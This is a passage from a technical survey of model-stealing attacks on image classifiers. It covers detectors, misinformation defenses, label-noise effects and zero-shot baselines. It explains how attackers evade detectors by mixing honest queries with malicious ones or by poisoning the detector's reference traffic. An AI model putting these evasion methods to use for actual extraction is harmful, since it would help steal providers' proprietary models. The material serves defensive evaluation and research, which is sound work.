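Halving the attacker's share of the traffic, ρ, cuts the squared distance to a quarter. In a window of n honest queries, the estimate of that squared distance fluctuates around zero by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. Detection therefore depends on n · ρ² · MMD²(P_a, P_b), so if the attacker's share halves, the window must be four times as long to detect the attacker equally well.

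In Liu and colleagues' experiments, detection improved with longer windows and a larger share of attack queries. When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, they detected 1.2% of windows of 100 queries and 74.4% of windows of 1,500. At a 10% share, they detected 4.8% and 93.6%. False alarms stayed between 0% and 1.2% of honest windows. For windows of 1,500 at the 5% share, a looser threshold raised detection from 74.4% to 83.6% and false alarms from 0% to 1.6%.

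When attack queries made up at least half of the window, the detector caught nearly all of them at every window length tested. A short window is therefore enough to catch an account that sends only obvious attack queries. It is a problem when the attacker mixes in honest traffic or sends queries that resemble honest ones, because a small distance between P_a and P_b reduces the product just as a small share of attack queries does. If an attacker's images are a tenth as far from honest images as ImageNet photographs are, the detector needs about a hundred times as many queries.

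A simplified example shows the effect on a small attack. Suppose each image gets a suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's images score on average 0.1 higher than honest ones. If the detector averages an account's scores and flags 5% of honest accounts, it detects an attacker after n queries with probability

Φ(0.1·√n − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 26% after 100 queries, 72% after 500 and almost 100% after 5,000. An attacker with 500 images has finished before the evidence is conclusive.

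Pal and colleagues tested dilution on images by letting attackers mix innocuous queries with their malicious ones, at the threshold of 0.25. VarDetect caught the attackers when 15% of the queries were malicious, except in the ImageNet attack on traffic signs, which it caught at 25%. On clothing, it missed attackers when 5% were malicious. Pal and colleagues count the extra innocuous queries, up to about six for each malicious one, as a burden on the attacker. That is true for a large attack, but at 15%, an attacker who needs 500 malicious queries has to send only about 3,300 in total.

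Attack queries that go unnoticed can also end up in the provider's record of honest traffic. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of that record with attack queries, detection at the 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, detection fell to 0.3%, and the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

### What the provider can send back

Blocking an attacker cuts off further answers, but it leaves them with a clean training set and reveals that the provider has noticed. Returning altered answers avoids both problems, because the attacker keeps paying for queries and mixes bad answers with good ones. However, an honest customer flagged by mistake would notice a block and could complain, but might rely on wrong labels without realizing it. In the earlier example with 10,000 accounts, 495 honest customers would receive wrong labels.

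The simplest alteration is to return a random label. *D-ADD* does this for each flagged query, giving either a random class or random probabilities. Three other methods select the wrong answer less arbitrarily.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, replace answers only for images that look unfamiliar to the target. Their detector uses the target's highest class probability, and treats an image as familiar if this exceeds a threshold. To sharpen the difference, they train the target to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees images from a separate collection of outliers. A second network, the misinformation model, supplies the wrong answers. Its training minimizes

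−log(1 − m_y(x))

where m_y(x) is the probability it gives to the true class y of a training image x. The loss falls as that probability approaches zero, so the second network learns to avoid the right answer. A gradual switch passes from the target's answers to the false ones as an image looks less familiar.

Prediction Poisoning, an earlier method by Orekondy and colleagues, alters the probabilities for every query, honest or not. As Kariyappa and Qureshi describe it, the target returns

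y′ = (1 − α)·y + α·η

where y is its real answer, η a poisoned set of probabilities and α the weight of the poison. Each answer the copy trains on pushes its weights in some direction, called the gradient. The method picks η to make the angle between the gradients from the real and altered answers as large as possible, and is therefore also known as MAD, for maximizing angular deviation. The owner cannot see the copy, so the method estimates the gradients on a substitute network. Gradient redirection, which Mazeika, Li and Forsyth proposed in 2022, also works through the returned probabilities, but tries to turn the copy's training toward a direction the owner has chosen.

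Both methods can lose much of their force if the attacker discards the probabilities and keeps only the top class. Suppose a target gives 90% to a warbler and 2% to a sparrow. Even if η puts all its weight on the sparrow, the top class changes only when

α / (1 − α) > 0.90 − 0.02

that is, when α exceeds about 0.47. With any weaker poison, the attacker still recovers the correct hard label. The copy is then no worse off than one trained on hard labels from an undefended target, which in the tests of Orekondy and colleagues kept most of its accuracy.

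The poison can change the top class more easily when the target is unsure about an image. If the two highest probabilities are 30% and 25%, an α of 0.05 is enough to swap them. Hard labels therefore undo the poison most reliably when the target is confident, as it tends to be on images like its own training data. Stronger poison would change more top classes, but it would also give honest customers more wrong answers, because the method alters every response.

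A defense that never changes the top class cannot make the copy less accurate than it would be if trained on correct hard labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi include in this group defenses that add noise to the probabilities without changing the top class and defenses that return only hard labels.

Random labels and Adaptive Misinformation avoid this weakness in principle, because the top class they return is usually wrong. *D-ADD* lists Adaptive Misinformation, Prediction Poisoning and gradient redirection as unsuitable for targets that return hard labels. This is a competitor's assessment, and it seems too strict for Adaptive Misinformation, because a provider could return the misinformation model's top class for clearly unfamiliar images. The method would fail for borderline images, where the correct class may still have the highest probability after real and false probabilities are mixed.

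Kariyappa and Qureshi compared the two methods on a flower classifier, at settings where each left the target about 91% accurate. The copy reached 63.6% accuracy under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. A provider that alters only suspicious answers can make them much more wrong without reducing accuracy for honest users, if its detector picks the right ones.

### What random labels leave behind

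Suppose a detector flags a share d of an attacker's queries and the provider gives each of them a label drawn at random from all K classes. Assume also that whether the detector misses an image has nothing to do with what the image shows. The attacker receives the correct label if the detector misses the query, and occasionally by luck if it does not:

P(correct label) = (1 − d) + d/K

P(any particular wrong label) = d/K

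Dividing the first by the second shows how far the correct label stands out:

ratio = 1 + K·(1 − d)/d

At a detection rate of 95%, the correct label is about 1.5 times as likely as any particular wrong one with 10 classes, 6.3 times with 100 and 11.5 times with 200. The number of correct answers is the same in each case, but with more classes, each wrong label appears less often among the random ones.

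A copy trained on unlimited data of this kind would learn these frequencies. With 100 classes, it would give the correct class a probability of only 6% and every other class just under 1%. Its top class would still be correct every time, so the random labels would greatly reduce its confidence without reducing its accuracy.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested how closely real networks approach this ideal by adding r randomly labeled images for each correctly labeled one, which corresponds to a detection rate of r/(1 + r). On handwritten digits, a network still exceeded 90% accuracy with 100 random labels per correct one (a 99% detection rate). On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one (a 91% detection rate). On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one (an 83% detection rate),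 the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 70% of images.

They attribute the result to the way each training step averages the gradients from a batch of images. Gradients from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made training more robust to the noise, which supports this explanation.

The same experiments show why this offers little help to an attacker with few queries. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones (22,000 images in total), and about 10,000 when each came with fifty (510,000 images). If an attacker sent 5,000 queries and the detector flagged 98% of them, the attacker would have 100 correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding random ones. A better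 detector does both, because it replaces more of the correct labels with random ones.

However, their networks learned from scratch, while many attackers start from a pretrained model that already sorts images fairly well. At the opposite extreme, an ideal copy groups the attacker's images perfectly by class and only has to name each group, using the most frequent label in it. The next table shows how often this would work at a detection rate of 95% if the attacker's images were spread evenly over the classes.

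| Classes | Ratio of the correct label to any one wrong label | Correctly named groups, 5,000 queries | Correctly named groups, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | about 94% | over 99% |
| 100 | 6.3 | about 39% | over 99% |
| 200 | 11.5 | about 22% | about 99% |

With 5,000 queries, the target with 200 classes is the hardest to copy, even though it has the highest expected ratio of correct labels to any one wrong label. Each class receives only 25 labels. On average, just over one of these comes from a query the detector missed, and in 28% of classes the detector misses none. The other labels are spread randomly over the 200 classes, but the same wrong label often appears twice by chance, which is enough to outnumber a single correct one. With 50,000 queries, each class has enough labels for the correct one to stand out, and random labels then offer almost no protection against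 such a copy.

The leftover signal among random labels could explain why a copy still works after an attack with many queries on a complex dataset. It is a poor explanation for a copy that scores well after a few hundred or a few thousand queries, unless many more answers got through unaltered than the detection rate suggests.

The calculation changes if the misses depend on the image, as they usually will. A detector tends to miss the images that most resemble the target's own, which are probably the most useful to the copy. The misses may also cluster by class. Suppose the detector flags 95% of queries overall, but all its misses fall in 10 of 100 classes, where it flags only half. In those ten classes, the correct label is 101 times as likely as any particular wrong one, so the copy can learn them well, though it learns nothing in the other ninety.

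Rolnick and colleagues did not test label noise that depends on the individual image, but one of their experiments suggests that it could favor the attacker. When they attached the random labels to CIFAR-100 images instead of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only half as much, and random labels on meaningless pixel noise did no noticeable damage. If a detector flags mainly unrelated pictures, the random labels go to images that matter less to the copy's accuracy, while relevant images keep their correct answers.

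The result also depends on how the provider chooses wrong labels. In another test, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. The network coped until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. A provider that always picks a wrong class, and never the correct one by luck, changes the ratio to

(K − 1)·(1 − d)/d

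At a detection rate of 95%, the correct label is about 0.5 times as likely as each wrong label for 10 classes, so the copy would learn to prefer wrong labels. For 100 classes, the correct label is still 5.2 times as likely. If the provider instead gave all flagged images of a class the same wrong label, the correct label would be only 0.05 times as likely as that one, regardless of the number of classes. Consistent wrong labels should therefore work better than random ones on targets with many classes, at least while the attacker does not recognize the pattern.

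### The copy under D-ADD

*D-ADD* measured how much its random labels damage a copy. The attackers used Knockoff Nets with full probabilities and knew the target's architecture. The table also includes the paper's results for Adaptive Misinformation.

| Target | Attacker's images | Queries | Copy, no defense | Copy, Adaptive Misinformation | Copy, D-ADD | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 60,000 | 97.2% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 10% |
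| Clothing | Digits | 60,000 | 48.7% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 12.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | 15,620 | 82.4% | 27.2% | 6.9% | 6% |

D-ADD reduced every copy's accuracy almost to chance, while the target model lost at most 0.4 percentage points on benign test images. Copies made by a generator-based attack that used only hard labels scored between 2.9% and 12.7% under D-ADD, compared with 67% to 98% without a defense.

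Adaptive Misinformation had no visible effect on CIFAR-100, and weak detection is a plausible cause. It detects attack queries using the target's highest probability. A plain detector based on the same signal missed 60% of attack queries on CIFAR-100 and 34% on CIFAR-10 when it let 95% of honest queries pass. Most of the answers the attacker received on CIFAR-100 may therefore have been correct.

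The D-ADD result on CIFAR-100 is harder to reconcile with the calculation above. Its detector missed 4.8% of attack queries at a threshold that let through 95% of queries from honest users, and the threshold used against the copies was probably even more lenient. At a 4.8% miss rate, about 2,400 of the 50,000 answers would have been correct. An ideal copy could have made good use of those answers, but this copy reached only 3.2% accuracy.

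Several differences from the ideal case probably contributed. The attacker's images came from different classes than the target's, and even 50,000 correct answers produced a copy that scored only 49%. The attacker also used one fixed training recipe, whereas Rolnick and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for each level of noise. An attacker who adapted the training to noisy labels might do better than 3.2%, though the small number of correct answers would still limit the copy.

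*D-ADD* also tested attackers who mixed in real images from the target's own source, up to one for every ten unrelated images. It compared a copy trained on all the answers with one trained only on the real images.

| Target | Real images | All queries, no defense | All queries, D-ADD | Real images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.4% | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
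| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 52.3% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 14.0% | 33.2% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 100 | 80.6% | 11.5% | 31.6% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 500 | 85.9% | 12.4% | 51.8% |

*D-ADD* counts this as a success, because under the defense the unrelated images made the copy worse than it would have been without them. That is good evidence that the defense works against mixing, but an attacker who knows about it can leave out the unrelated images. The detector would then be unlikely to flag the remaining queries, so most of the answers would be correct. With 5,000 real images alone, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 70.5%, three quarters of the target's accuracy, and with 500 the flower copy reached 51.8%. Mei and colleagues found the same pattern with their earlier version of the defense, whose windows held 64 images in this test. Their CIFAR-10 copy scored 25.9% when trained on the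 mixed queries under the defense and 70.8% when trained on only the 5,000 real images.

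## How much can be learned from a few images, with and without the target

When attackers in *D-ADD* trained copies on real images alone, part of the copies' accuracy came from the target's answers, which a defense can withhold or falsify. The rest came from the attackers' own images and starting model, which a defense can't influence. Even a perfect detector could have removed at most the accuracy that came from the target's answers.

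### What a pretrained network already contains

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn a picture x into its features, φ(x), which respond to shapes, textures and parts of objects. The last layer computes a score for each class from these features, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

q(x) = softmax(W · φ(x) + b)

W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. An attacker with a pretrained network can leave φ unchanged and train only W and b. This is called linear probing. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another), has about 303 million weights, but linear probing with ten classes trains only the 10,250 in its last layer.

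If the features already place pictures of the same class close together, a few answers per class are enough to name each group. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, plotted the features that several pretrained networks compute for CIFAR-10 images. The larger vision transformers separated the ten classes clearly without having been trained on CIFAR-10. The classes overlapped more in the features from ResNets, an older family of networks. Raj and Varma suggest that an owner who builds on such a transformer adds little beyond the last layer, which an attacker with equally good features can copy easily. The plots make this plausible but don't test whether the layer is easy to copy.

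General features also work well on difficult tasks. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports 79.8% accuracy on CUB-200 for a last layer trained with true labels on image features from LLaVA, a public general-purpose model for images and text. The bird classifier that Orekondy and colleagues copied scored 76.5%. LLaVA's features therefore contained most of the information needed to distinguish the 200 species before the last layer was trained on their labels.

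Papers on model stealing often don't say whether the copy started from pretrained weights, which a reader needs to know to judge this effect. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, only 18 do. Nine of these trained the copy from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both.

### Learning curves on CIFAR-10

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) varied the number of queries while holding much else constant. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only hard labels, using 180 combinations of copying network, images, query budget and selection method. The copying networks were SimpleNet, which started from random weights, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which were pretrained on ImageNet.

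The table shows the accuracy of copies of one target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch that scored 93.6%. The attacker chose images at random from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10, which covers the same subjects, or from a set of images generated with Stable Diffusion.

| Copy | Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Original | 50.4% | 72.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 90.5% |
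| ResNet-18, pretrained | Original | 82.3% | 89.1% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | Original | 79.4% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | Same-subject | 71.3% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | Synthetic | 66.1% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 77.1% |

The pretrained ResNet-18 did better with 1,000 original images than SimpleNet did with 10,000. Pretraining is the most likely reason, but the two networks also differ in design, and SimpleNet has fewer than half as many weights. SimpleNet's design can't explain the whole difference, because it reached 91.8% when Oliynyk and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 as one of the targets. The gap between the two networks also shrinks from 32 points at 1,000 queries to 5 at 45,000, as expected if pretraining makes up for missing images. A ResNet-18 copy trained from random weights would show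 whether pretraining is the reason, but Oliynyk and colleagues didn't test one.

The original images were probably all or mostly the target's own training images. A network usually reproduces the labels it was trained on, so nearly all the answers in the first three rows must have been the true labels. That would also explain how some copies outscored the target.

Using same-subject images lowered the attacker's score by 11 points at 1,000 queries and 6 at 45,000. The real gap may be larger, because CINIC-10 includes pictures from CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet pictures may overlap with those used for pretraining. At the smallest budget, synthetic images did only 5 points worse than same-subject ones, but adding more of them helped much less. An attacker with no real images might not notice this, because the copies scored above 93% at every budget on synthetic images held back for checking.

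A copy that starts from random weights also seems to do better when the target started from random weights. With 45,000 synthetic images, SimpleNet agreed with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on 68.3% of test images, and with a pretrained ResNet-34 on 51.0%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 24.6% and 23.6%, so the difference doesn't appear in a small attack.

Active learning made little difference at the smallest budget. In this method, the attacker trains a first copy and uses it to choose the images expected to improve the next copy most. With synthetic images, this changed the copy's accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.2 points at 1,000 queries, and raised it by 3.6 to 4.9 points at 10,000. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that a copy trained on very few answers cannot yet be used to identify the most valuable images.

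Training on images that the attacker never sends to the target can help more. Oliynyk and colleagues compare their results with those of an attack by Jagielski and colleagues that used semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. That copy reached 90.6% with 1,000 queries, against a target with 95.8%. The attack had the advantage of receiving full probabilities, so its result isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, an attacker with a small query budget can train on many images, and a detector can examine only those sent to the target.

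### Five thousand unrelated photographs

CIFAR-10 images are the best data an attacker of a CIFAR-10 classifier could hope for. Raj and Varma studied an attacker in a weaker position, who had 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and received hard labels. The attacker used 500 of the labeled photographs to choose training settings and trained on the other 4,500.

The seven targets were four ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and three vision transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million images in 21,841 classes. The owner then trained either only the last layer or the whole network on CIFAR-10, Indoor-67 or Caltech-256. The four copying models were a ResNet-34, two vision transformers and a version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The table gives results for ViT-L/16 as the copying model, with only its last layer trained.

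| Task | Target (layers the owner trained) | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 (last) | 80.7% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 (all) | 98.4% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 (last) | 97.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Indoor-67 | ResNet-18 (last) | 54.7% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| Indoor-67 | ResNet-101 (all) | 82.6% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| Indoor-67 | ViT-L/16 (last) | 87.4% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
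| Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 (last) | 67.8% | 47.4% | 46.2% |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet-101 (all) | 88.7% | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Caltech-256 | ViT-L/16 (last) | 94.1% | 62.8% | 62.9% |

On CIFAR-10, a few thousand hard labels for unrelated photographs were enough to train a copy almost as accurate as the best targets. Oliynyk and colleagues report that an earlier copy by Atli and colleagues reached only 53.6% after 100,000 queries with hard labels. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the more accurate copy probably did better mainly because it started from a stronger model. That model's 21,841 pretraining classes almost certainly cover CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so the copy only had to match categories it had already learned to ten output names.

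On Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, the copies of the ViT-L/16 targets kept about two thirds of the target's accuracy, compared with 97% on CIFAR-10. Five thousand queries are therefore nearly enough to match the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, the easy task, but leave a gap of about 30 points on the other two.

The copy's starting model also matters on Caltech-256. Raj and Varma attacked the same ResNet-18 target, which scored 67.8%, with two copying models and trained only the last layer of each. With the same number of queries, a ResNet-18 copy reached 18.8% and a ViT-L/16 copy reached 47.4%. A larger model isn't always better, though. Against the smaller targets on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, a ResNet-34 with all its layers trained sometimes matched or beat the transformers.

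Raj and Varma conclude that targets built on large pretrained models are easier to steal. This is clearest when the owner trains only the last layer, which left the ResNet targets quite inaccurate. When the owner trained all layers on Caltech-256, fidelity was 61.7% for the ResNet-101 target and 57.0% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Their results are better evidence that the attacker's pretrained model plays a strong role than that owners should avoid building targets on large pretrained models.

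### The target as a supplier of labels

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish between what an attacker learns from the target and what the attacker already had. They describe an attacker by the images it has from the target's own source, the images it has from elsewhere, and the rule it uses to choose which images to send. Published attacks vary all three at once, so a good result could come from a better method or from better images.

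Their baseline attacker holds a random share of the target's actual training images, queries the target with only those images, and trains a copy on the answers. The CIFAR-10 target scored 95.5%. The copy reached 79.21% with 10% of the target's training images (5,000) and 92.1% with half of them. These copies most likely started from random weights. If so, the 5,000-image result for a ResNet without pretraining falls between SimpleNet's 72% and the pretrained ResNets' 89% at the same number of images, which suggests that both architecture and pretraining contribute to the difference in the earlier table.

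Unrelated images add almost nothing once attackers have enough relevant ones. Shafran and colleagues then let attackers fill the rest of a 50,000-query budget with random pixels, house numbers or CIFAR-100 images. An attacker with 1% of the training images improved by up to 50%, but one with half of them improved by at most 1.4%.

In the next experiment, the baseline attacker trained one copy on the target's soft labels, one on its hard labels, and one on the dataset's true labels. The three copies were almost equally accurate for any given share of the training images, and they learned at about the same speed when the attacker held 30% of the images. Shafran and colleagues found the same on Indoor-67, CUB-200 and Caltech-256, where the copies started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34. They conclude that the target acts as a "labeling oracle" that provides the attacker with a label for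 each image and very little else.

This result depends partly on the choice of queries. The attacker sends the images the target was trained on, and a network tends to return its training labels for such images with high confidence, so the soft, hard and true labels are nearly the same. On fresh photographs, a bird classifier with 76.5% accuracy would give the wrong hard label for almost one in four, and its soft labels could show which species look alike. Shafran and colleagues expect fresh images from the same source to work about as well for the attacker, but the three kinds of label may differ more on those images.

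Soft labels did help attackers who had few relevant images. The next table shows copies trained on a share of the CIFAR-10 training images plus enough other images to reach 50,000 queries.

| Share of training images | Other pictures | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random pixels | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.1% | 75.3% |
| 10% | Random pixels | 81.3% | 82.6% |

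A hard label for an image of random pixels is almost meaningless, but a soft label still carries some information about every class, as soft labels did in the Knockoff Nets attacks.

### Removing the information from unrelated queries

Unrelated queries can help only if the target's behavior on them is connected with its behavior on relevant images. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates two classes by the line y = αx, where only inputs with x between 20 and 80 matter to the task. If the same line continues outside that range, two queries anywhere are enough to find α. If the boundary bends at 20 and 80 and follows a different line on each side, an attacker who doesn't know the relevant range must estimate five numbers, which takes at least six queries. With one more bend on each side, the attacker must estimate nine numbers, which takes at least ten queries.

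Shafran and colleagues built a modified target on this principle. It returns the real answer when the real classifier's confidence in an image exceeds a threshold, and a false one otherwise. They modeled the typical outputs for each class and divided each class's training images into five groups by their features. The target matches a low-confidence image to the nearest group, which is linked to some other class, and returns a typical output for that class. The false answers look genuine, and similar images tend to receive the same false class, so the copy can learn a pattern unrelated to the task.

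Against this target, the extra queries lost most of their benefit. They matter most to attackers with few relevant images, whose accuracy fell toward or below that of an attacker who sends no unrelated images. ImageNet queries had helped these attackers considerably on Indoor-67, CUB-200 and Caltech-256, and the modified target reduced that benefit too. The extra images were the same against both targets, so the earlier gain must have come from the target's answers.

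The modification resembles Adaptive Misinformation, but Shafran and colleagues present it as a measuring tool, not a defense. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it gave false answers to 15.9% of honest test images and lowered the target's accuracy from 95.5% to 84.1%. With a threshold of 95%, it gave false answers to 40.5% of those images, and accuracy fell to 60.4%.

### Copies that no detector could have prevented

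Suppose an attacker already has 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and sends them to the target. The detector flags every query, and the provider returns nothing. The attacker then trains on the images' original labels and gets a copy about as accurate as one trained on the target's answers. The defense blocked every query, but someone who looked only at the copy's accuracy would conclude that it had failed.

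When the attacker has the images but not the labels, the defense helps only if labels are hard to get elsewhere.

Images of everyday objects are easy to get labeled without the target. Shafran and colleagues estimate that commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. Compared with the $2,400 estimate, an attack that needs 20 million synthetic queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. An attack that uses 3,000 original images would break even at $0.80 per query.

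By this calculation, small attacks with good images can still save money. At four cents per label, the higher of the two estimates, 5,000 labels cost $200, while the same number of queries costs $5 to $10 at the prices mentioned earlier. That saving is too small to matter to a company that wants to sell a competing service. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data, where both images and labels are likely to cost more.

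*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case. Its main target sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant. An attacker without medical training can't label these images, but can choose queries from the 15,800 frames in a public collection of 64 ultrasound videos. With 5,000 queries and hard labels, the best copy reached 77.05% accuracy, compared with 90.16% for the target. In earlier work, two radiologists scored 70.0% and 68.3%.

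The best copy also learned from the frames the attacker had not sent to the target. The attacker first trains a model on the target's 5,000 answers, then uses it, together with a running average of the new copy, to guess labels for the remaining frames, and keeps only the confident guesses. This step raised that copy's accuracy from 71.31% to 77.05%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 images, so the improvement would be seven more images classified correctly.

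Here the target supplied labels that the attacker would otherwise have had to buy from specialists, so a defense that withholds them has real value, though it is hard to say how much. The public videos are already labeled malignant or not malignant, but Raj and colleagues deliberately did not use these labels. Training a model on them would show how well an attacker could detect cancer without the target.

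### The no-target baseline

The no-target baseline is the accuracy that the same attacker reaches with the same images and starting model, but without the target's answers. In their guidelines for evaluating attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing a new attack with earlier ones that make the same assumptions. That comparison shows which attack is better, but most of the success of both could come from the same pretrained model.

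Without the target's answers, the attacker needs another source of labels. It can use the true labels if the images come with them, and otherwise it can pay people to label the images or use a public model. An attacker that has only unrelated images and doesn't know what the output classes mean has nothing to train on, so the baseline is guessing. The original Knockoff Nets attacker was in this position, so the accuracy of its copy of the bird classifier depended on the target, no matter how much the pretrained features helped.

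An attacker who knows the names of the classes can avoid training altogether. CLIP and similar models convert both pictures and text into lists of numbers and place a picture close to a description that fits it. To classify a bird, the attacker writes a short text for each species, such as "a photo of a barn owl", and picks the species whose text is closest:

class(x) = the k for which cos(v(x), tₖ) is largest

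Here v(x) is the vector for the picture, tₖ is the vector for the text of class k, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the task.

Recent papers report zero-shot scores for three datasets used repeatedly in work on model stealing. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports scores for CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports scores for two newer models, SigLIP and FG-CLIP, and *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (2026) covers CUB-200.

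| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.2% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | – | – | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | – | 62.0% |
| CoCa ViT-L/14 | – | – | 70.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 92.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| FG-CLIP | 93.9% | 76.4% | – |

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a similar figure of 62.3% for CLIP on CUB-200. For general objects, *No Hard Negatives Required* reports that SigLIP scores 88.0% on Caltech-101, a smaller predecessor of Caltech-256. This score is only a rough guide to Caltech-256, which has more than twice as many classes.

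Several copies described as stolen do no better than these models, which were built without querying a target. SigLIP scores 71.1% on CUB-200, while the copy that Orekondy and colleagues made with 60,000 queries reached 68.0%. In *D-ADD*, the copy of an undefended CIFAR-100 target scored 49.3% after 50,000 queries, well below the zero-shot score of the weakest model in the table. The scores here are a realistic baseline for an attacker today, who can download any of these models, though they are not strictly the no-target baselines for those earlier attackers, who started from older or smaller models.

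Zero-shot scores also limit how much the target can add. When *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* trained the models further on labeled bird photographs, SigLIP's score rose from 71.1% to 81.6% and the largest CLIP's from 62.0% to 85.4%. A target that mainly supplies labels for the same photographs could therefore add roughly 10 points to a copy based on SigLIP and 23 to one based on that CLIP model.

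On specialized images, the baseline can do worse than guessing. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports 92.2% accuracy for SigLIP on CIFAR-10 but 8.3% on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven classes, where guessing would get about 14%. General models also have trouble labeling images when the classes differ only slightly. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several other models fell as the questions moved from broad groups of animals toward single species, and at the finest level the models struggled to tell close relatives apart.

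In few-shot learning, the attacker has a few labeled images per class, rather than none or a full set. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) tests this in a setting meant to exclude classes that the model learned in pretraining. The best scores it lists for CUB-200 rise from 12.4% with one image per species to 57.7% with eight and 68.8% with sixteen. Sixteen images per species is 3,200 labels, close to the query budget of a small attack. The low score with one image suggests that much of the zero-shot accuracy above comes from the same birds, or even the same photographs, appearing in the pretraining data.

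An attacker will use the best of these options, so the fairest baseline is the highest-scoring one available to the attacker. In the invented bird case at the beginning, the copy scored 60% without the detector and 57% with it. If the attacker had started from CLIP ViT-B/16, which scores 55.4% on CUB-200 without any help, the target's answers would have added 4.6 points without the detector and 1.6 with it, even though the drop from 60% to 57% looks like a failed defense on its own.

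## How dataset complexity affects the copy and the detector

Papers on model stealing tend to treat CUB-200 as a complex dataset and CIFAR-10 as a simple one. The two datasets differ in at least six ways, and not all of them help the attacker.

### What makes a dataset complex

A dataset's number of classes, training images per class and image resolution are easy to measure. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on ImageNet, contains 150,528.

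Similarity between classes and variation within a class are easiest to measure together, using the features that some network computes. If μⱼ and μₖ are the average features of classes j and k, and sⱼ² and sₖ² are the mean squared distances of their images from those averages, then

separation(j, k) = ‖μⱼ − μₖ‖² / (sⱼ² + sₖ²)

A low value means the classes overlap. They may look alike, as two species of sparrow do, or the images within each class may differ widely, as photographs of kitchens do. The value depends on the network that supplies the features, so a dataset can be complex for a small network trained from scratch but fairly simple for a large pretrained one.

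Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of pixels. One estimate uses the distances aᵢ and bᵢ from each of N images to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors:

d = N / Σᵢ ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

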